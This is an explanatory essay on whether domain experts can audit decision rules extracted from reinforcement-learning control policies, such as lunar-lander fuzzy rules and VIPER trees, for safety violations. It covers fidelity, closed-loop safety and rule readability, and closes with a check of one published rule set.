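# Can domain experts audit decision rules extracted from a control policy for safety violations?

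## What is being audited, and what counts as finding a safety violation?

A control policy is the function a controller uses to choose an action from the state it observes. In a household thermostat, the state is the room temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the manufacturer wrote the policy. For harder tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, engineers can have a computer find the policy by reinforcement learning. The computer tries an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over many steps. The learned policy still assigns an action to every state, which Saulières (2026) writes as π(s) = a in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. But no person chose the assignments, and for complex problems π is usually a neural network.

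A network computes its action by multiplying the state by a table of numbers, called weights, applying a nonlinear function to each result, and repeating this with the next table. Even a small network has many weights; Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists 4,996 for one that steers a simulated lunar lander. No single weight stands for "low" or "too fast", and each affects the response to many states, so a safety engineer cannot tell from the list what the craft will do ten metres above the ground. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), written from a control engineer's standpoint, says there is "only a limited grasp" of what such networks do internally.

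AI models have recently begun to help diagnose faults from a network's weights, but they are still far from being able to do a safety review. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the weights of a network controlling a simulated lander that hovered and never landed, along with the simulator's source code and one recorded flight. In all five attempts, the model correctly reported that the network held vertical speed at zero and barely responded to altitude. When Kundu asked which standard control task a network had learned, the model was right in only 7 of 20 attempts under one design and 6 of 20 under another, and mostly guessed from the number of inputs and outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the same model on small image classifiers and found that its arithmetic was accurate at the first and last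 layers, but found no sign that it traced the computation in between.

Rule extraction, or distillation, fits readable rules to the recorded behaviour of a trained policy network. The resulting set of rules is called a surrogate. Each rule has an IF part (the antecedent), which gives the conditions under which it applies, and a THEN part (the consequent), which gives the action. *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules* (Araballi, Khan and Mohan, 2026) applies this method to a lunar lander. It claims that domain experts can read the rules and catch the unsafe ones, a claim that is common in the field but seldom examined.

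### Network, rule program, printout

An invented craft that can only move up and down is enough to show what such an expert might be looking at. Its state is its height and its downward speed; its action is a thrust between 0 (engine off) and 1 (full power). Suppose that an extraction method prints two rules:

- IF height is LOW THEN thrust = 0.9
- IF height is HIGH THEN thrust = 0.2

These rules are fuzzy, so each applies to a degree from 0 to 1, called its firing strength. Suppose LOW's firing strength falls linearly from 1 on the ground to 0 at 100 metres, and HIGH's is 1 minus LOW's. At 10 metres, LOW's is 0.9 and HIGH's is 0.1. The surrogate uses these strengths as weights to average the two consequents, 0.9 for LOW and 0.2 for HIGH, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

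In the kind of fuzzy system that Araballi and colleagues use, a rule's consequent is a linear formula in the state, but the printout replaces it with a single number. Suppose the fitted formula for the LOW rule is 1.5 − 0.06 × speed. In the recorded flights, the craft was always flying at about 10 metres per second when it got low, so the printout shows 0.9, the formula's value at that speed. At 20 metres per second, the formula gives 0.3.

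| | Thrust at 10 m, falling at 10 m/s | Thrust at 10 m, falling at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| The rule program fitted to it | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| The LOW rule as printed | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An expert checking the requirement "never cut thrust when low and fast" would approve the printout. But the rule program breaks the requirement, because it throttles back just when the craft is falling fastest. The network meets it, at least in this state, so the expert is wrong about the program and right about the network only by luck. The expert could also miss a violation by the network elsewhere. If the network shuts the engine off in a narrow band of heights and speeds that no recorded flight entered, neither the program nor the printout will show it.

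What the audit should examine depends on what will fly the craft. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (2022) contrasts rule summaries made after training, which leave the original policy in charge, with methods that restrict the policy itself to a readable form. If the network stays in charge, the audit should be about its behaviour, and the rules are evidence of uncertain quality about that behaviour. If the rule program takes over, the network no longer affects safety, and the audit should be about whether readers can tell from the printout what the program will do.

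The usual measure of the link between the network and the extracted program, or surrogate, is fidelity, the share of tested states in which the surrogate's action matches the network's. If actions are continuous, someone has to decide how close counts as a match. Fidelity also depends on which states are tested. Suppose that, of 1,000 test states for the invented craft, 980 have ordinary speeds and 20 are low and fast. A surrogate that matches the network in all of the 980 and none of the 20 has a fidelity of 98%, but all its errors are in the states a safety reviewer cares about. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs, and adds that it does not measure accuracy against observed outcomes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which surrogates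 must equal the original at every point of the domain, but notes that the most common surrogates need to agree with it only on a finite set of instances.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) gives experimental grounds for keeping these questions apart. It splits auditability into six properties and measures each separately, including how much of a policy's behaviour the rules cover and whether two policies act alike. Networks trained independently on the same task yielded rule sets with a good deal in common (an overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical). Yet the networks chose the same action in only 51.4% of new states, no better than chance. A reviewer who had approved one network's rules would therefore have had little reason to extend that approval to another network with similar rules.

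### One action, or the whole flight

The requirement "never cut thrust when low and fast" is a state-action property, which a reviewer can check from one state and one action. "Never hit the ground above 3 metres per second" is a trajectory property, which applies to the whole sequence of states and actions. It is a property of the closed loop, meaning the controller and the physical system together, where each action changes the next state.

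The formal literature defines open-loop and closed-loop safety separately. In open-loop verification, as described in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, then tries to show that none of those inputs leads to an unsafe output. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a neural feedback system by its initial states, equations of motion, disturbances, time horizon, and the unsafe states at each step. Safety then depends on whether the system's trajectories reach those unsafe states. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018) states that methods for verifying input/output properties cannot verify properties of the closed-loop system, because they leave out the dynamics of the system being controlled.

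Whether the invented craft's HIGH rule is safe depends on the strength of the engine, which the rules don't give. Suppose full thrust slows the craft by 6 metres per second every second, after gravity. At 10 metres, falling at 20 metres per second, a controller gives full thrust and holds it. No reviewer could object to that action, but the square of the impact speed is 20² − 2 × 6 × 10 = 280, so the craft hits the ground at nearly 17 metres per second. To touch down at 3 metres per second, it needed to start braking at about 33 metres. The fault lies in the HIGH rule, which looks harmless but holds thrust at 0.2 however fast the craft is falling.

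Judging whether a single action is safe is even harder when its outcome is random. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) use a toy world with a pit in the middle and a slippery floor, where a move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. An agent at the edge of the pit that steps directly away from it still has a 10% chance of falling in, so the state is dangerous even if the agent takes the best available action. Katz and colleagues conclude that a model of the dynamics is needed to work out which outputs a controller must produce to be safe, and they criticise earlier verification work for checking properties that a human designer had simply specified.

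The two kinds of property can be linked by deriving a set of safe actions from constraints on the states. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a set derived this way from one that someone specifies directly. The derived set contains only actions that keep the system in states from which it can still continue safely. For the invented craft, the states from which a landing at 3 metres per second is still possible are those where speed² ≤ 12 × height + 9. At 10 metres, the limit is about 11.4 metres per second. With this inequality, a reviewer doesn't have to guess what counts as "fast" in "low and fast", and can learn something about the landing by checking actions one at a time.

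Not every trajectory requirement reduces this easily. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period must stay under a limit. No single state violates that requirement, so the method labels trajectories as safe or unsafe. Some failures are not safety violations in the technical sense. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) repeats the standard definition, under which a property is a safety property if every violation shows up within a finite initial sequence of events and nothing that follows can undo it. "Never hit the ground too fast" is a safety property, while "eventually land" is a liveness property, because at any moment a landing may still be to come. Kundu's hovering lander, which landed in none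 of 1,024 test flights, could therefore pass a rule-by-rule safety review and still be useless.

### What success would look like

Defining safety violations so that each one has a finite record helps auditors, because a finding is then a counterexample, meaning a concrete state or sequence of states in which the required property fails. If a reviewer thinks a rule looks wrong, that is a suspicion until someone shows a state in which the program or the network takes the bad action.

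The natural score for a reviewer is the detection rate, the share of unsafe rules or rule sets that the reviewer identifies. Computing it requires knowing how many unsafe ones there were. Developers of automated monitors get that number by running the system and labelling what happened. *SMARLA* (2023), a program that monitors a reinforcement-learning agent and predicts safety violations before they occur, predicted 99 of 99 violations in one simulated task, 132 of 132 in another and 40 of 59 (68%) in a highway-driving task. For human reviewers, the obvious equivalent is to plant unsafe rules and count how many they find.

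A reviewer who flags everything detects 100% of violations, so false alarms count as well. These are safe rules, or safe rule sets, that the reviewer flags. Both figures bear on the conclusion a regulator would most like to hear, that nothing unsafe remains. One counterexample proves a rule set unsafe, but proving it safe requires covering every state the rules may have to handle. A reviewer who finds no violations has not done that.

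Without measuring how often a reviewer catches unsafe rule sets, nobody can say how much a clean review should change anyone's confidence in a rule set. In a made-up example, 20 of 100 rule sets are unsafe, and the reviewer catches 70% of the unsafe sets and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The reviewer passes 6 unsafe sets and 72 safe ones, so about 8% of the approved sets are unsafe, down from 20% before the review. If the reviewer caught only 40% of the unsafe sets, about 14% of the approved sets would be unsafe.

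### The claim

Araballi and colleagues list verifiability among the benefits of their extracted lander rules, writing that "Domain experts can audit for safety violations". In their example, an expert would immediately flag a rule to "shut off thrust when altitude is low and velocity is high", and they say their own rules "exhibit no such issues". They also list accessibility, describing the plain linguistic terms and rule structure as intuitive even to non-experts and "essential for regulatory acceptance". Later they go further, saying that engineers could document, review and certify a 16-rule policy, which they consider impossible for a network with 10,000 parameters.

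The example is a state-action property, and it is easy to audit because the fault is visible in the wording of a single rule. The remark that the rules have no such issues is a stronger claim, because it asserts the absence of faults instead of identifying one. It is less clear whether that claim covers the rules or the network they were extracted from. Araballi and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the rules and then retrain a misbehaving agent, which treats the rules as evidence about the network. But certifying a 16-rule policy makes most sense if the rules themselves will control the flight.

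The paper reports fidelity (81.48% for the 16-rule version), the average error in the actions, the similarity of the flight paths over ten runs, and three scores of its own for how concentrated, complete and varied the rules are. A computer can calculate all of these without anyone reading a rule. The paper reports no test with human reviewers, so it has no detection rate or count of false alarms, and "immediately flagged" is a prediction about experts. This is typical of the field. Saulières surveyed 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, and 55 included a user study.

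## How are rules extracted, and what does the reviewer get to read?

Extraction methods differ in which states they record, how they weight those states and what kind of rule they fit. A reviewer sees only the finished rules, but these choices determine which parts of the network's behaviour can appear in them.

### VIPER: a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which produces a decision tree. Each branching point compares one state variable with a threshold (is the height below 40 metres?), and the answer determines which branch to follow. The path ends at a leaf, which holds an action. Each leaf gives one IF-THEN rule, with the comparisons along the path as the IF part and the leaf's action as the THEN part. A state reaches exactly one leaf, so two rules never apply at once.

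The simplest approach would be to record the network's own runs and fit a tree to them. But the tree is an imperfect copy, and when it takes over the controls, its small errors lead to states that the network never entered and the recordings don't cover. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an older method for imitating a policy, solves this by letting the copy drive and looking up what the network would have done in each state. VIPER adds a weighting step to DAgger:

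1. Run the current policy and record the states it passes through. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there.
3. Add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the pooled data, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
5. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that keeps choosing the comparison that best separates the actions.
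6. Repeat, then keep whichever tree performs best in testing.

For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds and recorded 10 runs in each.

The weight in step 4 is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the expected reward lost by taking the worst available action once in state s. V(s) is the expected total future reward if the network acts from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the controller takes action a once in state s and the network acts from then on. The minimum is over all available actions.

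Suppose a good landing earns the invented craft from the previous section 100 points and a crash earns 0. When the craft is falling slowly at 80 metres, a moment of the worst thrust still leads to 98 points, so the weight is 2. At the last height from which the craft can still brake in time, a moment with the engine off makes a crash certain, so the weight is 100. VIPER therefore picks the second state 50 times as often as the first.

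Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial task to show why it isn't enough to count how often two policies agree. An agent moves along a corridor, and the largest reward is down a side exit near the left end. A policy of always going left agrees with the best policy in every state except the one beside the exit, so the agent walks past the exit and earns nothing. A policy of always going right disagrees with the best policy in almost every state, but it leads the agent to another reward nearly as large. A procedure that minimises mismatches would choose the policy of always going left, while VIPER's weighting favours always going right.

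The weighting also makes the trees smaller. A tree needs more branches wherever the network's action changes, even if the change has no consequences. In Pong, for example, it may make no difference whether the paddle moves or stays still while the ball is travelling away. The weighting makes such states rarer in the training set, so CART gains little by adding branches for them. To get a perfect score of 21 in Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (branching points and leaves together), while plain DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger 3,459.

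The weight measures lost reward. If the designers' reward doesn't penalise a hazard, the states where that hazard arises get no extra weight, and CART may merge them with harmless ones. For networks that output only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network assigns to an action, which may have little to do with how dangerous the action is.

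### Fuzzy rules: averages of formulas

Trees are awkward for a continuous action such as thrust because each leaf normally holds one fixed value. The tree has to approximate a smooth throttle curve in steps, and a close fit takes many of them. The fuzzy rules of Araballi and colleagues avoid this by blending formulas. Their procedure doesn't use VIPER's repeated rounds or its weighting of states by how much a wrong action matters. They recorded 5,000 state-action pairs from the network's landings and fitted the rules to 80% of them, so the rules reflect only states that the network itself reached.

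The lander's state consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt angle, the rate of rotation, and one for each leg's contact with the ground. The K-means algorithm groups the recorded states into one cluster per rule. It assigns each state to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats. Each cluster becomes the antecedent of its rule, with a centre c and a spread σ for every variable.

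A membership function then measures how well a variable's value s fits the cluster. The triangular version is 1 at the centre and falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of 1.5 spreads:

μ(s) = max(0, 1 − |s − c| / 1.5σ)

The Gaussian version is a bell curve, exp(−(s − c)² / 2σ²), which approaches 0 but never reaches it. The rule's firing strength, α, is the product of the memberships for all eight variables, so a triangular rule doesn't fire if any variable is out of range.

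The consequent is a linear formula, f(s) = w·s + b, which multiplies each state variable by a slope and adds a constant. To find the slopes and the constant for each rule, Araballi and colleagues use weighted ridge regression, which minimises

Σ α(sⱼ) × (aⱼ − f(sⱼ))² + λ‖w‖²

where aⱼ is the network's action in recorded state sⱼ. The firing strength α makes each formula fit best where its own rule applies most strongly. The last term, with λ set to 0.1, discourages steep slopes. To choose an action in a new state, the program averages the formulas' outputs, weighted by firing strength:

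action = Σ αᵢ fᵢ(s) / Σ αᵢ

Suppose this method finds two clusters for the invented craft. The BRAKE cluster is centred at 24 metres and 9 metres per second, with spreads of 20 metres and 4 metres per second. The DESCEND cluster is centred at 78 metres and 15 metres per second, with spreads of 40 metres and 4 metres per second. The craft is now at 30 metres, falling at 12 metres per second.

| | BRAKE | DESCEND |
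|---|---|---|
| Membership of height | 1 − 6/30 = 0.8 | 1 − 48/60 = 0.2 |
| Membership of speed | 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 | 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Firing strength | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Formula for thrust | 0.3 + 0.05 × speed − 0.005 × height | 0.13 + 0.01 × speed |
| Formula's output | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The action is (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.65, which neither formula gives by itself.

If the craft falls at 16 metres per second at the same height, the thrust is less than half its value at the lower speed, although a reader would expect more braking because both formulas give more thrust at higher speed. The thrust drops because 16 is more than 6 above BRAKE's centre of 9, so BRAKE's firing strength is 0. DESCEND fires at only about 0.17, but it is the only rule left in the average, so its formula alone sets the thrust, at 0.29. Above 21 metres per second neither rule fires, and the averaging formula divides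 zero by zero.

Gaussian rules can't leave such gaps, because each one always fires a little, but this gives the reader more rules to combine. Araballi and colleagues describe a sample state in which only 2 of the 16 triangular rules fire appreciably, at about 0.7 and 0.28. They suggest that a Gaussian version might activate six to eight. Their concentration score is the sum of the rules' squared shares of the total firing strength. The triangular rules average 0.814, which is what two rules would score if they split the weight about 90 to 10. The Gaussian rules average 0.723, equivalent to a split of about 83 to 17.

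A complete rule for the lunar lander contains 34 numbers, many more than its printed form. It has eight centres, eight spreads, and a formula for each of the two thrusters with eight slopes and a constant. A set of 16 rules contains 544 numbers. One printed rule gives only four numbers and no spreads or slopes. It applies when the horizontal position is near −0.13 and the horizontal velocity near −0.36, and prescribes a main thrust of 0.20 and a side thrust of −0.08.

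A printed rule would be closer to the real one if its consequent, the "then" part, were constant. Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022), in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, used fuzzy rules that give each available action a fixed score. The controller blends the scores across rules and takes the action with the highest result. They also merged nearly identical fuzzy sets and deleted conditions that had almost no influence. For Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, this left two rules that anyone can check: they depend only on velocity and push the car the way it is already moving. For a lunar lander, four rules matched the network's performance in about half of the runs, but Gevaert and colleagues no longer considered the rules easy to interpret because they had too many inputs. The number of rules can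 therefore be a misleading measure of readability, since four rules over six variables may be harder to read than a dozen over one.

### Three other kinds of printout

Boolean rules are the closest to ordinary sentences. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* applies them to an agent that crosses a grid in which some squares contain lava. The "if" part of a rule lists alternatives joined by OR, and each alternative is one or more conditions joined by AND. For example, a rule could be "turn if there is lava ahead, or if there is a wall ahead and an empty square to the left." One set of rules predicts whether the agent turns or goes forward, and another predicts the direction of the turn.

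The printout lists six rules, each with the share of cases in which the agent's action agreed with it. The share is 99% for "turn if there is lava ahead" but only 58% for "turn if there is a wall ahead". The two rules look equally sensible, so without these figures a reader would have no reason to trust one more than the other. The researchers chose to write the rules in terms of the contents of six squares in front of the agent. The network works from an image of the whole grid, so it may respond to things outside those squares that can't appear in a rule.

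For continuous actions, *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) fits a tree whose branching points can test a weighted sum of several variables. On a graph of the state space, such a test is a slanted line, which can replace a long staircase of single-variable comparisons. Each leaf holds a linear formula. The method then merges neighbouring regions where one formula fits nearly as well as two, and drops variables that contribute little. It also collects a wider range of states than Araballi and colleagues do, by adding random noise to the network's typical states and, like DAgger, gathering new ones while the rules control the system.

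For a task in which a motor swings a pendulum upright, the extracted rules are short enough to print in full, with three conditions and four regions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also printed an ordinary decision tree for comparison, but it was so long that they left out 204 lines. Reading the shorter version still requires arithmetic. One of its conditions, with the signs reversed, is 0.24 × y + 0.97 × angular velocity ≥ 0.60, where y is a coordinate of the pendulum's tip. For a simulated swimming robot, a single condition adds up two joint angles, two linear velocities and a rotation rate, each with its own weight. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues concluded from the largest weights that this condition describes a folded body with little upward motion. This summary is plausible, but a safety reviewer needs to know the exact boundary.

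Six language models compared ORCAID's rules with ordinary decision trees on nine tasks, and all six judged ORCAID's rules more explainable on seven of them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left a survey of human readers for future work, so these judgments are weak evidence of how well a safety engineer could review the rules.

Rules can also come from written explanations. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) convert each measurement into a level such as low, medium or high, cluster the recorded states for each action, and fill in a sentence template with the common conditions. In their industrial example, a controller adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas. To explain when the controller tilts an antenna upwards, the system lists combinations of interference, signal quality, signal strength, throughput and current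 tilt, joined by OR, with a percentage after each.

To test the sentences, Terra and colleagues turned them into a program. The same condition can appear under several actions, because states that call for different actions may fall into the same levels. The program gives each condition a weight based on how often it went with each action, then picks the action with the highest total. If a state fits no condition, the program uses the nearest one. The program could complete Mountain Car and came close to the network's performance on antenna tilt, but it failed at balancing a pole and at landing. The sentences omit the fallback and the exact thresholds, which a reviewer would need to predict what the program does. Even familiar words may mislead a reviewer. In Terra and colleagues' example, an expert counts signal quality as high above 13 decibels, while the data may suggest a cut-off of 10.

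### What a reviewer has to keep in mind

| | Rules in one example | Rules that apply in one state | Consequent | What a condition tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree by Bastani and colleagues | 385 (perfect Pong) | exactly one | a fixed action | one variable against a threshold |
| Fuzzy rules by Araballi and colleagues | 16 (lunar lander) | one or more, averaged | a linear formula, printed as one number per thruster | closeness to a centre |
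| Rules in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* | 6 (lava grid) | any number | a fixed action | what a nearby square contains |
| Slanted rules by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | 4 (pendulum) | exactly one | a linear formula | a weighted sum of variables |
| Rules from text by Terra and colleagues | about 15 to 21 (average over four tasks) | any number, with weights to decide | a fixed action | a level such as low or high |

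Overlap between rules probably matters more to a reviewer than the number of rules. Paths through a decision tree don't overlap, so a reviewer can check each one separately. Fuzzy rules can fire together, and the effect of each then depends on the others, so the reviewer also has to check combinations. A set of 16 rules has 120 possible pairs. Many of these never fire together, but the reviewer needs the spreads of the membership functions to know which.

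When a rule's consequent is a linear formula, the reviewer has to find the worst value it gives over the region where the rule fires. "Thrust = 0.9" is a single value to check, but BRAKE's formula gives anything from 0.18 to 1.05 (more than full power) over its region. Finding the worst value takes a minute with two variables, but with eight the reviewer needs a computer.

Experts can understand each form of rule only if its variables mean something to them. The lunar lander trees in *ReShap* (2026) split on position, velocity, angle and leg contact, while its Atari trees split on F1 to F16, sixteen quantities that a neural network computed from the screen. An expert can follow a path through an Atari tree without knowing what situation it describes. Gevaert and colleagues likewise consider fuzzy rules sensible only for inputs that carry meaning.

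### Where reading stops being practical

The smallest published surrogates are easy to read. Bastani and colleagues' tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart has three nodes (one comparison and two actions). Their tree for a simplified version of Pong has 31 nodes and so 16 rules, about as many as the lunar lander's fuzzy rule set. A careful person could read the Pong tree in an afternoon, but it took a solver to find the starting position from which it loses.

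The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and six motors, is at the other extreme. Bastani and colleagues' tree for it scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189, but it has 9,757 nodes, or 4,879 rules. At one minute per rule, a reviewer would need 81 hours to read them and would forget most of them before finishing. Bastani and colleagues wanted VIPER to produce trees that a computer could verify, so by their standard this is not a failure.

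Later methods haven't made the half-cheetah readable. ORCAID's rules for it have a size of 3,215, counting coefficients and conditions, and earn 78% of the network's reward. An ordinary tree has a size of 6,032 and earns 47%. The reduction is much larger for the lunar lander, from 4,099 to 316, but 316 coefficients and conditions are still a lot to check by eye. Recent trees for cooperating agents are also large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports one tree per agent, with 50 input features and about 1,800 leaves, or rules, at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. It describes the features that the trees split on most often as an interpretable audit trail. A reviewer may learn from these features what the controller relies on, but not what it does in any particular state.

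Developers can shrink a tree by pruning it. Ringer and Tokic (2026) write in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that extracted trees often stay too large for people to understand reliably. They cut a tree for the continuous lunar lander from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its reward fell from 90% of the network's to 78%. Their best method deletes the least-visited branches first and restores a deletion if the average reward drops too far. The pruned tree is therefore easier to read partly because it has fewer branches for rare events. This is worrying for a safety audit because the controller may hardly ever use a branch meant for emergencies. If the emergency doesn't come up in the test runs, deleting its branch won't lower the average reward, so the method won't restore it.

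It is hard to say how many rules are too many. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but they concede that a larger tree with clear variables may be easier to read than a smaller one without them, and call for user studies. Judging from these examples, I would guess that a few dozen non-overlapping rules with fixed actions and named variables are practical to read in full, and that several hundred are not.

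Papers already deal with the problem by printing only part of the tree. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) extracted a tree with 100 leaves from a network that reroutes power through a small simulated grid. They call the tree small enough to inspect directly, and it is much smaller than their alternative, a collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total. But it is 18 levels deep, and their diagram shows only the top three, which can hold at most eight of the 100 rules. *ReShap* also prints its trees only to a depth of three, but the fidelity and reward it reports are for the full trees.

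## What does a close reading of one published rule set show?

Araballi and colleagues print four of the 16 rules they extracted for the lunar lander, explain each one in words, and say that the extracted rules contain no unsafe prescriptions. Anyone can test this claim because the lander simulator's documentation and source code are public. The reading below uses the printed rules, the simulator's files and arithmetic that a reader can redo by hand. It does not come from a published review.

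| Rule | Printed conditions (approximate centres) | Main thrust | Side thrust | Explanation by Araballi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position −0.61, height 1.98, horizontal velocity −0.37, vertical velocity 0.12, tilt −0.03, rotation −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.71 | moderate upward thrust, strong correction to the right |
| 3 | position −0.76, height 3.04, vertical velocity 0.21 | 0.41 | −1.74 | strong upward thrust, aggressive correction to the right |
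| 10 | tilt 0.20 | −0.37 | 0.02 | main thrust nearly off so that gravity can realign the craft, minimal side thrust |
| 14 | position −0.13, horizontal velocity −0.36 | 0.20 | −0.08 | gentle upward thrust, small correction to the right |

Position and height are zero at the landing pad, and positions to its left are negative. Vertical velocity is positive when the craft is rising. Tilt is in radians, so 0.20 is about 11 degrees.

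### Checks that need only the paper

Araballi and colleagues promise five representative rules but print four. This is probably an editing slip, and a fifth rule would not have changed much. Readers can't see the other 12 of the 16 rules, so they have to take the safety claim on trust for those.

None of the four printed rules mentions a descent. Only Rules 1 and 3 give a vertical velocity, and in both the craft is rising slowly. Araballi and colleagues' example of an unsafe rule, shutting off thrust when low and fast, applies to a descending craft. The four rules therefore leave out the part of the flight where that fault would occur, or at least don't identify it.

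According to their explanations, Rules 1, 3 and 14 all correct to the right, but their side thrusts are 0.71, −1.74 and −0.08. If the sign gives the direction, at least one explanation is wrong. A reader can notice this without knowing anything about spacecraft, but can't tell from the paper which sign means right.

In their abstract, Araballi and colleagues describe a rule under which a lander drifting left at high altitude thrusts upward and corrects to the right. That sounds sensible, and a reviewer who read only this description would probably approve it. The reviewer would not notice that the side thrust in Rule 3, the printed rule for the highest altitude, has the opposite sign to Rule 1's.

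Another error is in the score that is supposed to show how few rules a reader has to consider at once. This is the concentration score from the previous section, which Araballi and colleagues call Fuzzy Rule Activation Density, or FRAD:

FRAD = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

The score is 1 if a single rule fires and 0.5 if two rules fire equally. Economists use the same formula, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how much a few companies dominate a market.

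Araballi and colleagues report a FRAD of 0.89 for their sample state, where Rule 2 fires at about 0.7 and Rule 16 at about 0.28. The shares are 0.7/0.98 = 0.714 and 0.28/0.98 = 0.286, and their squares add up to 0.59. Rounding can't explain the difference, because two rules would have to split the weight about 94 to 6 to score 0.89. If other rules were also firing faintly, the calculated score would be even lower.

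The error matters because Araballi and colleagues conclude from the 0.89 that an auditor would mainly consider Rule 2, "with minimal ambiguity". Neither Rule 2 nor Rule 16 is printed, but if they prescribed main thrusts of 0.2 and −0.6, the stated firing strengths would give a blend of 0.714 × 0.2 − 0.286 × 0.6 = −0.03. A negative main thrust turns the engine off in this simulator, although the dominant rule alone would have it running. With a split of 94 to 6, the blend would be 0.15 and the engine would run. An auditor could safely ignore Rule 16 in the second case but not in the first. The error concerns one state, and the average FRAD of 0.814 may still be correct.

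### Checks against the simulator

Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation page of the software library that supplies the simulator, gives the conventions needed to turn the printed numbers into engine commands. Both thrust values run from −1 to 1. The main engine is off below 0, and its power rises from 50% to 100% as the value goes from 0 to 1. The side engines are off between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, one of them fires at 50% to 100% power.

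The documentation is less clear about direction. It says the "right booster" fires above 0.5, which could mean a booster that pushes right or one mounted on the right that pushes left. For the version of the lander with on/off engines, Gymnasium calls action 1 the left engine and action 3 the right one. DI-engine's *LunarLander*, another project's guide to the same simulator, reverses these labels.

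The source code in *lunar_lander.py*, from an older release of the simulator, shows that a side thrust above 0.5 pushes an upright craft to the right. The thrust acts above the craft's centre, so it also tips the craft to the right, and the main engine then pushes it to the right as well. The file's simple demonstration controller outputs a positive side thrust when the craft is upright, motionless and left of the pad. plangym, a library built on Gymnasium's version of the lander, has the same engine code.

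If each rule fires alone and its printed numbers are its output, the engines do the following:

| Rule | Main engine | Side engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% power | 71% power, pushing right |
| 3 | about 70% power | full power, pushing left |
| 10 | off | off |
| 14 | 60% power | off |

Only Rule 1 corrects to the right. Rule 3 applies at a position of −0.76, and the simulator ends the flight with a 100-point penalty if the craft reaches −1. Araballi and colleagues call Rule 3 an emergency manoeuvre that keeps the craft from drifting off-screen, but as printed it pushes the craft towards the nearer edge.

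Rule 3's side thrust of −1.74 is also outside the permitted range. The simulator replaces values below −1 with −1, but only in the final action, after the program has averaged the rules, so the excess can still affect the result. If Rules 1 and 3, which both supposedly correct to the right, fire equally, the average side thrust is (0.71 − 1.74)/2 = −0.515. This is just past the threshold, so the craft gets a push to the left at about half power. If the program had limited Rule 3 to −1 before averaging, the result would have been −0.145, and neither side engine would have fired.

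The heights in Rules 1 and 3 are also odd. In the code, each flight starts at a height of about 1.41, at the top of the visible area. Rule 1's centre is 1.98, which Araballi and colleagues call a moderate altitude, and Rule 3's is more than twice the starting height. Gymnasium lists 2.5 as the upper bound for height, and the older code lists 1.5, with a comment that flights should realistically end long before getting that far out. The simulator has no ceiling, so a craft can reach these heights by flying upwards, but this would rarely help it land.

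I calculate from the engine strength and the craft's size and density in the code that about 57% power balances gravity. Both rules use more than that, so an upright craft that is already above its starting point and rising will climb faster. The demonstration controller would turn the main engine off at both centres. Describing Rule 1 as "a classic stabilization maneuver" is therefore too favourable, although climbing isn't a crash.

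#### Rule 10: the engine is off

Rule 10 comes closest to the fault that Araballi and colleagues say an expert would flag at once. Its printed condition is a tilt of about 0.20, with no limit on height or speed, so it applies both when the craft is high and slow and when it is low and fast.

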